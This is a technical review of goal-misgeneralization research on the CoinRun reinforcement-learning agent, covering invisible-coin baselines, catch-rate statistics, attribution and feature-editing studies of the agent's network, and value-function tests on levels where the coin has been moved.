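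The disagreement over which remedy to use is substantive. Treating the levels as part of the specification is good advice for CoinRun, where the researchers knew which feature would change and could easily vary it. Shah and colleagues think it is much harder to anticipate every relevant kind of variety. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learns before a pandemic that Alice meets her friends in restaurants, and keeps booking tables once the pandemic has made her prefer video calls. Its designers would have had no particular reason to include a pandemic in the training data. In cases like that, designers would know what to add to the training data only in hindsight, so the system itself would have to recognize that its training had left the goal open.

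## How the agent behaves when the coin is moved

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it on many levels where the coin has been moved, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. The catch rate (the share of levels on which the agent gets the coin) is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how often the agent would have hit the coin by accident. Three teams have compared the two, using different methods, and their results differ slightly.

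### Catches with an invisible coin

The most direct way to estimate how often the agent gets the coin by accident is to make the coin invisible. The coin is still in the level and touching it still gives the reward, but the agent's picture does not show it, so the agent cannot be aiming for it.

Shah and colleagues ran this test for *Goal Misgeneralization*. They dropped the coin at a random horizontal position and let it fall until it landed on something solid, so a character running along that surface could hit it without aiming for it. Their agents earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. Shah and colleagues concluded that the agents hit the coin by chance on their way to the end.

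The result does not depend on a quirk of one network, because it comes from ten agents trained with different random seeds, each of which played 1,000 levels. Unlike the original agent, these agents had a memory and could in principle have turned back for a coin that had scrolled out of view, but nothing in their scores suggests that they did. A very small effect could still have gone unnoticed, since with 10,000 plays of each kind, the standard error of the difference in catch rate (its typical chance variation) is up to about 0.7 percentage points, before allowing for differences between the agents.

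Koch and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline in the revised version of their paper. They counted how often the agent reached the end of the level without getting the coin. Puzzlingly, even the agent trained only with the coin at the end did this less often than the baseline predicted.

One possible reason is that the agent is slightly attracted to the coin. At the end of an ordinary level the character has to touch the coin, not just get near it, so the network may have learned to steer towards it over the last few steps. If some of that tendency carried over to coins in other places, the agent would catch a few more of them than it would by chance. It would then be able to see at least some moved coins, and "it runs to the end of the level" would be a good but incomplete description of its behaviour.

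The baseline may also be misleading, because the miss rate falls when more runs end with the character dead or stuck. Suppose that out of 100 runs with an invisible coin, 45 touch it, 50 miss it and 5 end with the character dead or stuck. With a visible coin, suppose 45 runs still touch it but 15 end with the character dead or stuck, which leaves 40 misses. The miss rate has fallen by 10 points without any attraction to the coin. A coin in an unfamiliar place might itself cause the extra deaths by disturbing the network's response to nearby hazards. That would be evidence that the network responds to the coin, but not that the agent pursues it.

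A baseline can also mislead if it comes from a different network. Two agents that both ignore the coin may take different routes, one along the ground and one across the platforms, and hit it at different rates. The test in *Goal Misgeneralization* avoids both problems because it used the same agents with and without a visible coin and counted rewards instead of misses. It is good evidence against a strong attraction to the coin in those agents, but it can't rule out a weak one in the agent that Koch and colleagues trained, which had a different training algorithm and no memory.

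### The test on 50,000 levels

Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels, as the original team had, and tested it on 50,000 different levels where the coin was still present but its position was random. For comparison, they used a simple "keep going right" policy, which picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. This policy doesn't use the picture, so it responds to neither coins nor hazards.

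The trained agent got the coin on 59.13% of the levels and the simple policy on 55.50%, a difference of 3.63 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain the difference, take the standard error of a catch rate p measured on n levels, which is √(p(1 − p)/n):

Trained agent: √(0.5913 × 0.4087 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0022

Simple policy: √(0.5550 × 0.4450 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0022

Difference: √(0.0022² + 0.0022²) ≈ 0.0031

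The standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, and the gap is more than 11 times as large. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.0 to 4.2 points. These figures assume that the simple policy also played 50,000 levels, but Armstrong and colleagues give that number only for the trained agents. Even so, the gap would fall within ordinary chance variation only if the simple policy had played fewer than about 700 levels.

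The calculation accounts for chance in the choice of levels but not in training. A second agent trained in the same way from a different random start might score a few points higher or lower. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a study of this kind of variation in 100 agents trained with different random seeds. The researchers were most concerned about a training procedure that produces equally capable agents with different preferences in new situations. The 3.63-point gap comes from a single CoinRun agent, so it is firmly established for that agent but much less so for the training procedure.

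The cause of the gap is also uncertain. Armstrong and colleagues consider it plausible that the trained agent is simply better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. The catch rate is the share of levels on which the character gets as far as the coin, multiplied by the share of those levels on which it then touches the coin. Suppose both policies touch 74% of the coins they get as far as. If the simple policy gets that far on 75% of levels and the trained agent on 80%, their catch rates are 55.5% and 59.2%. The trained agent's five-point advantage in getting as far as the coin would then explain the whole gap, even if the coin did not attract it.

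The trained agent's advantage in survival may well be larger than that. The policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained on blanked-out pictures reached the coin on only about half of ordinary levels, and a fully trained agent does much better. If the "keep going right" policy dies or gets stuck about as often as that policy, the trained agent should have got as far as the coin more often, by well over five points. Its lead in catches was only 3.63 points, so it would have to touch a smaller share of the coins it passes than the "keep going right" policy does. It might, for example, jump over more of them or treat a coin in an odd place as an obstacle. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the coin attracts the agent, repels it or makes no difference, because the two policies differ in much more than their response to coins.

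The score also can't be compared directly with the original team's results. Armstrong and colleagues note in a footnote that their figure is quite different from the published one, and that a member of the original team confirmed the baselines were different. An agent tested with an invisible coin can't see the coin but keeps its other skills, whereas the simple policy lacks those skills too. Failures were also counted differently. The trained agent failed to get the coin on 40.87% of levels, but that figure includes runs in which it died or got stuck, which Koch and colleagues counted separately from misses.

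### Runs past a visible coin

To support their explanation, Armstrong and colleagues looked at individual runs. In the clearest example, the agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin on the ground behind it. The agent makes no move towards the coin even though the coin is visible in the picture, so it has not lost track of the coin because of scrolling.

However, the character has to walk left to get this coin, and an agent trained on ordinary levels seldom has a reason to do that. The agent could respond to the coin and still have no habit of turning back. The situation is also unfamiliar, because in training the coin lay next to the wall and the run ended when the character touched it. A fairer test of whether the agent responds to a coin would put it ahead of the character, where a slightly earlier or later jump decides whether the character touches it.

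In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, there are monsters near the coin, and the trained agent stays on the left without approaching. A second agent, which the team had adapted to pursue the coin, jumps straight to it and finishes the level before the monsters arrive, which shows that the coin was within reach. According to the team, the trained agent waits because it is trying to go right, past the monsters, so they remain a danger to it. But an agent that did not recognize the coin would also wait, and this is a single level that the team picked to illustrate a contrast.

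The original team also checked whether only its own agent failed this way. It ran the network published with *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, on levels where the coin had been moved. This network also went past the coin to the end of the level, unless it happened to run into the coin. The check is valuable because the 2020 study examined in detail how the same network responds to coins in ordinary levels.

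The network still reached the end of the level without its velocity squares, but their absence may have affected how it responded to the coin. The team did not report a catch rate for the network, so the check shows that a network trained by other researchers can fail in the same way, but not how often it does.

### Why more runs would not settle it

One trained network might detect a coin only when it is next to the end wall, while another might detect every coin but have a policy that does not use this information in the middle of a level. These two networks could assign the same probability to every action in every picture. They would then behave identically whether or not the coin was moved, so testing them on 50 million levels instead of 50,000 would not help tell them apart.

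*Goal Misgeneralization* requires, among other things, that the model in an example have clear capabilities that it "visibly retains" in the new setting. The agent still jumps and dodges, which meets this criterion and rules out a general failure like the one Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues caused by changing the contrast of the pictures. However, the agent might still be failing to recognize coins in new places.

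If an agent reliably changes course because a coin is there, its network must be detecting something about the coin. The low miss rate in the revised paper by Koch and colleagues therefore matters more than its size suggests. Even a weak attraction to the coin, if it held up in a better-controlled test, would show that a moved coin can affect the policy.

### A test with matched pictures

A better-controlled test would change only the coin and measure the policy directly, without waiting to see whether the character happens to touch it. The experimenters would first collect many moments from moved-coin levels at which the coin is in the picture, ahead of the character and close enough to reach with a jump. They would then draw each moment twice, once with the coin (x₁) and once with background in its place (x₀), and give both pictures to the network. If π(a | x) is the probability that the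 policy assigns to action a for picture x, the effect of the coin is

D = ½ Σₐ |π(a | x₁) − π(a | x₀)|.

D is 0 if the coin makes no difference to the policy and 1 if the two pictures lead to entirely different actions. It can be above 0 even when the shift in action probabilities would rarely change the outcome of a run. One pair of pictures is enough to measure D for the original agent, because it has no memory. The agents in *Goal Misgeneralization* would also need to be shown the same earlier pictures in both cases.

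D measures the size of the response but not its direction. To find the direction, the experimenters could use the game to work out which actions bring the character closer to the coin, then check whether those actions become more likely when the coin is visible.

The test needs two controls. One replaces the coin with a plain yellow patch of the same size, because a network might react to any unexpected object. The other puts the coin in its usual place by the end wall. If the policy does not respond to the coin there, the agent probably never relied on it, and the coin's new position would not be needed to explain why the agent does not respond elsewhere.

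The experimenters could then run each level in full twice with the same random numbers, making the coin visible in only one run. Because Procgen games are deterministic, the agent would act identically in both runs until seeing the coin changed one of its actions, so any difference in outcome would be caused by seeing the coin. Matching the runs would also make the comparison more precise. If the outcome differed on 1,000 of 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference in catch rate would be at most about √1,000 / 50,000, or 0.06 percentage points, instead of 0.3 without matching.

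It would be sensible to repeat this with many trained agents and to record deaths separately from misses. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* offers a model for this, since its researchers tested every agent on the same 1,000 levels and measured preferences separately from capabilities. The possible results for CoinRun would mean different things:

| Effect of a visible coin on the policy | Interpretation |
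|---|---|
| Actions towards the coin become more likely, wherever it is | The agent detects moved coins and steers towards them |
| Actions change, but not towards the coin | The network responds to moved coins, but the agent does not pursue them |
| Actions change only when the coin is by the end wall | The agent uses the coin in its usual place, and may or may not detect it elsewhere |
| Actions do not change anywhere | The policy does not use the coin, and the network may or may not detect it |

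For the last two results, the experimenters would have to look inside the network. They could show it the same pictures and record activity in the part shared by the policy and the value function. If that activity reliably distinguished a coin from a yellow patch in the middle of a level, while the action probabilities stayed the same, the network would be detecting the coin but the policy would not be using that information. If it did not, the agent would have a narrow failure of recognition.

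## What the network detects in ordinary levels

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues found a coin feature in a trained CoinRun network. This feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that responds strongly to coins, and it usually raises the value function's prediction. It is the main evidence that a network trained on ordinary levels can recognize a coin. But in those levels the coin is always at the end, so it is hard to tell whether the network responds to the coin or to the end of the level.

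### The network

Hilton and colleagues trained their agent on the original version of the game for about 2 billion time steps, and it failed on fewer than 1 level in 100. Koch and colleagues later trained theirs for a tenth as long.

The researchers simplified the IMPALA design to make the network easier to study. The most important change seemed to be using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12. The features that identify objects were then concentrated in the third layer, which they call layer 2b. Earlier layers seem mostly to detect memorized colour patterns, and later layers mix objects in ways they found hard to decipher.

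Layer 2b has a grid of positions covering the picture, with 32 numbers, called channels, at each position. The filter sizes imply that each position draws on a 24 by 24 pixel patch of the 64 by 64 pixel picture. A patch that size can include both a coin and part of the wall beside it, so an apparent response to the coin may depend partly on the wall.

Next come two more convolutional layers, followed by dense layers that combine information from the whole picture. The last layer calculates the predicted value and the scores for the nine possible actions from the same 512 numbers, so the policy and the value function share everything except their final weights.

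### How the researchers traced the predicted value

Attribution divides a network's output among parts of its input or internal activity. Hilton and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients to divide the predicted value among the numbers in layer 2b. Let a be the activity of layer 2b for a picture x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(a). The credit given to each number in a is the corresponding entry of

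a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα,

where ∇F lists how sensitive the prediction is to each number, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item. In words, the method starts with layer 2b silent and scales its activity up to the actual level. It averages the sensitivity to each number along the way, then multiplies that average by the number itself. Hilton and colleagues approximated the average with ten stages, from α = 0.1 to α = 1.

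A simpler method that uses only the sensitivity at the actual level of activity can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a feature's activity is 2, and the prediction rises by 5 percentage points as the activity goes from 0 to 1 but stays flat from 1 to 2. The sensitivity at 2 is zero, so the simpler method gives the feature no credit. Integrated gradients averages the sensitivity over the whole path from 0 to 2. The sensitivity is 5 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 2.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the full 5 points.

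The credits always add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction with layer 2b set to zero. Positive credit marks activity that raises the agent's predicted chance of getting the coin, and negative credit marks activity that lowers it. The credit tends to fall on very few places. In one picture the researchers selected, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute credit.

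To find out which features mattered across many pictures, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). They sampled a few thousand pictures from the agent's play and built a table M with one row for each position in each picture and one column for each channel. NMF approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones,

M ≈ WH,

in which no entry is negative. Each row of H is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, and W records how strongly each direction is present at each position.

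Hilton and colleagues first applied NMF to the network's activity. They then applied it to the attributions, because a feature can respond strongly to something without affecting the prediction. Attributions can be negative, so they entered the positive and negative parts as separate rows. Most of the resulting directions were close to a single channel.

The researchers worked out what each direction detects by collecting the patches that produced the strongest responses and labelling them by hand. Of the 16 directions found from the activity, one detected coins, and others detected saws, the corners of boxes, the ends of platforms and long left-facing walls. When the researchers reduced the attributions to four directions, one still detected coins. The other three detected saws, enemies moving left, and the character or enemies moving right. Coins were therefore among the objects that mattered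 most to the predicted value.

Layer 2b also has a separate direction for long left-facing walls, like the one at the end of a level. This suggests that the layer does not merge the coin and the wall into one end-of-level signal, although later layers may combine them.

Labels based on the strongest responses can make a feature look more specific than it is. The researchers labelled one direction "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and all its example patches contain saws. In their interactive display, however, it often responds to platforms with no saw nearby. The coin feature may also respond to things that the strongest examples leave out.

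### What else activates the coin feature

Hilton and colleagues also searched separately at each position in the grid for the strongest response to each direction. For the coin feature, the left half of the result was mostly blank, because coins never appear in the left half of a picture. The picture is centred on the character, so the network never had to use a coin behind the character.

The convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole picture, so the coin feature would probably respond to a coin in the left half too. The dense layers have separate weights for different parts of the picture, and they were trained without any coins on the left. A network of this kind could therefore detect a coin behind the character without responding to it usefully. This may help explain why the agent that Armstrong and colleagues filmed kept jumping against the end wall with the coin behind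 it.

The one strong response on the left came from the top corner, where the game paints the velocity squares. The coin feature responds to the horizontal velocity square when it is white, which happens when the character is moving right at full speed. The square is always in the same place, so later layers can distinguish it from a coin. But activity in the coin feature does not prove that a coin is present, and switching the feature off may also remove information about speed. The Procgen version has no velocity squares, so the coin features of networks trained on it may work differently.

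The researchers found a third trigger by looking for time steps at which the result of an action differed sharply from the prediction. At one such step, the predicted value jumped from 95% to 98% and then fell back. The background contained a curved yellow-brown shape that happened to be next to a wall, and the network had mistaken it for a coin.

The value is a discounted probability of success, so the jump is easier to judge in time steps. For an agent certain to succeed, 95% corresponds to a coin about 51 steps away and 98% to one about 20 steps away. The false coin raised the prediction by as much as moving the end of the level about 30 steps closer would.

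In this accident, the predicted value rose without a real coin, which shows that a coin-like shape can affect the value function. The shape might not have had the same effect away from a wall, and the researchers report only this one case for coins. The rise was also too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so we can learn little from it about the policy.

The mistake fits the researchers' view that solving CoinRun takes little visual ability. They also tried to generate images that would strongly activate particular features, starting from random noise. This method often produces recognizable patterns for networks trained on photographs, but it produced only featureless clouds of colour for every layer of the CoinRun network except the first. They believe the network identifies objects by small configurations of pixels, which work well in the game but unpredictably outside it. The coin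 feature may detect little more than a few yellowish pixels in the right arrangement.

### Sharing credit between the coin and the wall

Attributions in the CoinRun network sometimes had an unexpected sign. In one picture, the saw feature had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at the position next to it. Hilton and colleagues suspected that this happens when things regularly appear together, such as the coin and the long wall at the end of every level.

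Suppose that the predicted value ought to rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall. It could also add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. More generally, if c is the contribution of the coin and w that of the wall, any pair with

c + w = 2%

gives the right prediction whenever both are in the picture. Training fixes the sum but not the way the network divides it. The coin lies to the left of the wall and might come into view a moment earlier, which would give training a little information about the coin alone, but probably not much.

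The network could also require both objects before it raises the prediction at all. If c and w now stand for the presence of the coin and the wall (1 if present, 0 if not), one such rule is F = 2cw. The sensitivity to the coin at stage α is then 2α, which averages 1 over the path from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients therefore gives 1% to the coin and 1% to the wall, exactly as it does for a network that simply adds 1% for each:

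| How the network predicts value | Credit to coin | Credit to wall | Effect of both | Effect of coin alone | Effect of wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1% for each | +1% | +1% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Adds 3% for coin, subtracts 1% for wall | +3% | −1% | +2% | +3% | −1% |
| Adds 2% only if both are present | +1% | +1% | +2% | 0 | 0 |

The first and third networks have the same attributions in any picture that shows both the coin and the end wall, but a coin without the wall affects only the first. Positive attribution to a coin at the end of a level is therefore weak evidence about how the network would respond to a coin elsewhere. Distinguishing these possibilities requires pictures that show only the coin or only the wall.

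### Editing the network

Attribution is calculated from the network, but the feature labels depend on human judgement. Hilton and colleagues tested some of those labels by editing the network's weights to blind the agent to one kind of object, then counting its failures.

Each feature is a direction v in the 32 channels of layer 2b. The researchers built the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²,

which removes the part of the activity that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They folded this matrix into the weights of the next layer, so the rest of the network no longer received the feature. Because most directions were close to a single channel, this was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel.

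They edited the feature for saws in one network and the feature for left-moving enemies in another, and tested each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels on which the agent failed, by the obstacle that caused the failure:

| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
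| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit greatly increased the failures it was meant to cause and had little effect on most other kinds. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also led to more collisions with right-moving ones, possibly because enemies can change direction.

The agent's actions caused the failures, so the edits show that the policy uses these features. The researchers had found the features through their effect on the value function, which means that, for saws and enemies at least, the same information reaches both outputs.

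The edits only partly blinded the agent. When the researchers made the saws invisible, the original network failed because of a saw on 32.20% of levels. Removing the saw feature instead increased saw failures by only about 39% as much as making the saws invisible did. Repeating the removal raised this to around half, but further repetitions damaged the agent's other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting saws, and it may have other ways of detecting coins too.

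The article reports no such edit for coins. Its evidence on the coin feature consists of examples, attributions and the misread background shape. No experiment therefore tested whether the policy uses the coin feature, as it uses the features for saws and enemies.

Applying the same edit to coins would be easy, since Hilton and colleagues published the weights and the method, but the results on ordinary levels would be harder to interpret. An agent that could not detect the coin might still complete nearly every level by running to the end. If the failure rate stayed the same, the policy might not use coins, or it might detect them in some other way. If the failure rate rose, the reason might be that the edit also removed information about speed, which the coin feature carries too.

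A better version would remove the coin feature only in the right half of the grid, where coins appear and the velocity squares do not. The experimenters could compare the predicted value and the action probabilities on the same pictures before and after the edit. If the value fell and the action probabilities stayed the same, the value function would depend on the coin feature but the policy would not.

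### Varied layouts, fixed coin

Hilton and colleagues could interpret the network's features only when it had trained on many game levels. Their proposed explanation, the diversity hypothesis, is that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of description, such as whole objects, if and only if its training examples vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the positions of objects but has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules, so the features the researchers could interpret were those that locate objects.

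They tested the idea by training networks on different numbers of levels, two for each number. Two researchers then independently judged how many of each network's features were interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. The averages are as follows:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
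| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

Interpretability and performance on new levels rose together. In a network trained on only 100 levels, the predicted value climbed smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps remained. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

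The judgements were subjective and sometimes differed widely. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess the number of training levels from how smoothly the predicted value rose. They stopped once they thought the trend was clear, and they call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

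The hypothesis is still a useful guide to what the network could learn from the training levels. A saw could be near or far, on a platform or at ground level, and beside almost any other object, so the need to survive in new levels created a strong incentive to detect saws themselves. The coin could appear at different places in the right half of the picture as the character approached, but it was always in the same position relative to the end of the level. Training on 100,000 or even 10 million such levels therefore created no more incentive to distinguish the coin from the end of the level than training on one.

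The network's coin feature is consistent with this, because a coin has distinctive colours and detecting it is an easy way to tell that the level is about to end. The feature is named for the patches that activate it, but in ordinary levels "end-of-level feature" would describe its use equally well.

### Later studies of CoinRun networks

The 2020 study remains the most detailed work of its kind. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites it as the in-depth analysis of a CoinRun agent.

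The most informative later evidence on coins comes from networks that predict reward instead of playing the game. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward from two successive pictures. The training data were about 900,000 time steps recorded while a trained agent played, and fewer than 1% of them had a reward. Always guessing the average reward would give a mean squared error of 0.92 on these data, while the two main networks had errors of 0.046 and 0.038.

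Filan edited pictures by hand to find out what the networks relied on, removing the coin from some and extending the platform past the coin in others so that no wall stood there. Neither kind of edit appeared to fool the networks, although the thesis gives no figures. This suggests that the networks responded to the coin and did not need the wall, even though the two go together in the levels that supplied their training data.

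The likely reason is that the reward networks predict reward at each step, whereas an agent's value function predicts future reward. As the character approaches the coin, the wall is in the picture for many steps, but the reward comes only on the step when the character touches the coin, so the wall is a poor predictor of reward at any single step. For predicting future reward, the wall is nearly as useful as the coin. The design of the reward networks also favours small details. They have five layers of 3-by-3 filters, so each position in the last layer depends on only 11 by 11 pixels, and they average over all positions.

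Filan also tested whether the networks represented the distance between the character and the coin, using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict a quantity from a layer's activity. On pictures with the coin in view, always guessing the average distance gave an error of 1.83. The best probe on the network with the shorter training gave 0.86, so it accounted for about 53% of the variation. A probe on an untrained network did no better than guessing, so training had produced some information about distance. By the last hidden layer, the probe's error was 1.82, so a linear probe could do little better than guessing there.

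The probe averaged each channel over the whole picture before making its prediction. This discards the positions of objects, so the probe could have scored badly on an earlier layer even if that layer recorded exactly where the coin was. This problem does not affect the last hidden layer, because the network itself averages that layer before predicting the reward. But a network can predict this reward from whether the character is touching the coin, without measuring how far away it is.

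The same networks made large errors on unfamiliar pictures. Touching a coin gives a reward of 10. For pictures of random pixels, the network with less training predicted an average reward of 7.3 when the two successive pictures were different and 9.9 when they were identical. A network can thus pass simple checks with the coin and the wall even though some of its responses have nothing to do with coins.

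Recent studies of CoinRun agents themselves add less evidence. Some use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Pandev (2025) made such maps for five types of agent in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, training each on 10 CoinRun levels for 1 million steps. For an agent with an added reward for curiosity, the maps came to highlight platform edges and "collectibles". The coin is the only collectible in CoinRun, so this suggests some response to it. But Pandev neither measured that response nor removed the coin to see whether the agent's actions changed. An agent trained on 10 levels may also have memorized them.

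Pandev also compared how well a second network could reconstruct the pictures from each agent's play, and took clearer reconstructions as a sign of better internal representations. But the second network was trained directly on the pictures, so its results depend on which pictures each agent encountered and do not show what the agent's own network detects.

Saliency maps have a more general weakness as evidence of what an agent relies on. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) found that altering the displayed score in the Atari game Amidar harmed an agent's performance to different degrees, but the saliency maps stayed similar. Likewise, a map that highlights the coin would not show what the agent does with it. Most studies also rely on a person looking at a few maps from a single agent, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

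*Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and used the agents' weights to predict how well they would play 500 new levels. Even with that many agents, predicting the score accurately does not show whether an agent's network represents coins.

A newer tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use sparse autoencoders mostly on language models, and there seems to be no published study that applies them to CoinRun. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, published in 2026, applied them to a network trained for a toy task and found some interpretable features, but also many that never became active.

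The study closest to CoinRun is of Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent collects up to three coloured keys and then a gem. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes a network reduced to five convolutional layers, the same reduction Hilton and colleagues used. The same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, at different strengths, rather than each object having its own channel. Sparse autoencoders showed the same pattern, which suggests that the sharing was not just a result of having too few channels.

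The Heist study also tested whether the network's activity affects where the agent goes. In a maze with one object in each arm, the agent normally went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. When the researcher set the activity to zero around all but one arm, the agent went to that arm every time. The maze had not changed, so the activity must have influenced the agent's choice. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test for coins in ordinary CoinRun levels.

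The Heist result also suggests caution about looking for a single coin channel. If CoinRun networks share channels among objects in the same way, removing one direction might leave some information about coins and remove information about other things. The overlap between coins and the velocity square in the 2020 network is a small example of such sharing.

*200 COP in MI*, a 2023 list of open problems in interpreting reinforcement learning agents, proposed using the 2020 study's techniques to predict that a CoinRun agent would misgeneralize. Attributions from ordinary levels would probably not be enough to predict this, because they can be identical for a network that responds to any coin and one that responds only to a coin beside a wall.

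## What happens to the coin signal when the coin is moved

Moving the coin lets researchers distinguish a network's response to the coin from its response to the end of the level. The team that ran the moved-coin experiment examined the internals of networks on moved-coin levels twice, in 2021 with the tools from *Understanding RL Vision* and in 2022 with more direct measurements of its own agent.

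The results address three separate claims. The network detects the coin if its internal activity reliably differs when a coin is in the picture. The value function uses the coin if that difference changes the predicted value, and the policy uses it if the difference changes the action probabilities. Neither output can use the coin unless the network detects it, but detection does not guarantee that either output uses it.

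The final layer of the 2020 network shows how this could happen. It calculates the predicted value and the nine action scores from the same 512 numbers. If a coin changes those numbers by δ, the value changes by

w · δ,

where w is the list of weights for the value. This product is zero for any δ at right angles to w, which leaves 511 independent directions in which the numbers can change without affecting the value. The action probabilities depend only on the differences between the nine scores, so keeping them fixed as well imposes at most eight more conditions. At least 503 directions then remain in which a coin could alter the network's activity without affecting either output. A change in a random direction would normally shift both outputs a little, but training on ordinary levels gave the network no reason to make those shifts large.

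### The 2020 tools on moved-coin levels

In the 2021 forum post announcing the experiment, Koch, Langosco and their colleagues asked whether the coin still raised the value function's estimate when it no longer influenced the policy, or whether it influenced neither. They used the network published by Hilton and colleagues, and the same attribution tools, to see what raised the predicted value on levels where the coin had been moved. The coin generally received no attribution on these levels, although it had received positive attribution on ordinary ones.

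The team also repeated the feature search with pictures from moved-coin levels. In ordinary levels, one feature had stood out as the coin feature. In the moved-coin levels, several features had many coins among their strongest examples, but some of these features' examples also showed saws and others showed coloured ground. No feature appeared to detect coins independently of their surroundings. The team called the results "somewhat inconclusive" and thought the network was sensitive to the coin in some way they could not specify.

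The mixed features may have depended on the coin's surroundings all along, rather than appearing because the network's coin detection broke down. In ordinary levels those surroundings are much the same, so a feature that needs both the coin and its surroundings looks like a pure coin feature until the surroundings vary. The example patches are also large enough to include a coin's neighbours, so a patch with a coin and a saw may come from a feature that responds to only one of them.

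The team considered a third result clearer. They plotted the predicted value throughout one run on a moved-coin level and compared it with what was on the screen. The value may have risen when the coin appeared, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view. They concluded that both the value function and the policy had come to favour the end of the level over the coin.

For the value function, this conclusion depends heavily on a single run, and a commenter on the post asked whether the team had tried several. For the policy, it depends on the agent's behaviour, because the attributions traced only the predicted value. A reader who summarised the post nevertheless wrote that the tools showed both the value function and the policy responding much more to the wall than to the coin.

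### Jacob Hilton's comments

Jacob Hilton, the 2020 study's lead author, agreed in a comment that the agent is best described as trying to get to the end of the level. His reservations were about the analysis of the network.

The network had trained on the original game, but the moved-coin levels used the Procgen version, which lacks the velocity squares. Their absence could have weakened the coin's attribution, especially as the coin feature also responds to one of the squares. Hilton pointed out that his supplementary material included weights and interfaces for both versions. Running the network on ordinary Procgen levels, with the coin at the end, would show whether the coin loses its attribution there too, in which case moving it was not the cause.

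Hilton also pointed out that the team had used the moved-coin levels both to choose the features and to calculate their attributions. The method selects a few directions that account for most of the attribution. If the coin's share shrank, the method might leave out the old coin direction even though it still had some effect. Under the usual squared-error measure, a direction whose attributions fall to a quarter of their former size contributes only a sixteenth as much to the total that the method is meant to reproduce. Hilton suggested keeping the directions found in ordinary levels and calculating their attributions in the moved-coin levels.

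He also warned against relying on a feature's strongest examples. A feature that responds only slightly to coins may still have a coin in most of its strongest examples, because that small addition is enough to rank those patches highest. So the features with many coins in their strongest examples may mainly detect saws or ground.

Even if the loss of attribution is real, it could arise in two parts of the network. The early layers might respond less to a moved coin, or they might respond as before while the later layers give the response less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture. Integrated gradients cannot separate these cases by the credit alone, because the credit is the feature's activity multiplied by the average sensitivity of the predicted value to it. With invented numbers:

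| Situation | Activity of coin feature | Average sensitivity | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end of the level | 2 | 1% | 2% |
| Moved coin, detected less | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Moved coin, detected equally but given less weight | 2 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Moved coin, both weaker | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Only a fall in the original coin feature's activity would be evidence that the network has trouble recognizing the coin. A simple check would be to compare that activity at the coin's position between the two kinds of level. The 2021 analysis did not report this comparison, so the lost attribution does not show whether the network could still detect the coin.

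### Predicted value with and without a coin

For the revised paper, Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues measured the value function of their own agent directly, which avoided the mismatch between game versions. They took 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without, and compared the average predicted value. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

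A value function that fully tracked the coin should have predicted a much higher value with the coin in view. Suppose the agent is certain to survive, the end of the level is 200 steps away, and a coin comes into view 20 steps ahead. With a discount of 0.999 per step, the value of getting that coin is 0.999²⁰, or about 98% of the full reward. If the agent had to go to the end for it, the value would be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The coin should therefore raise the prediction by about 16 percentage points in the middle of a level, and by much more if the end is further away.

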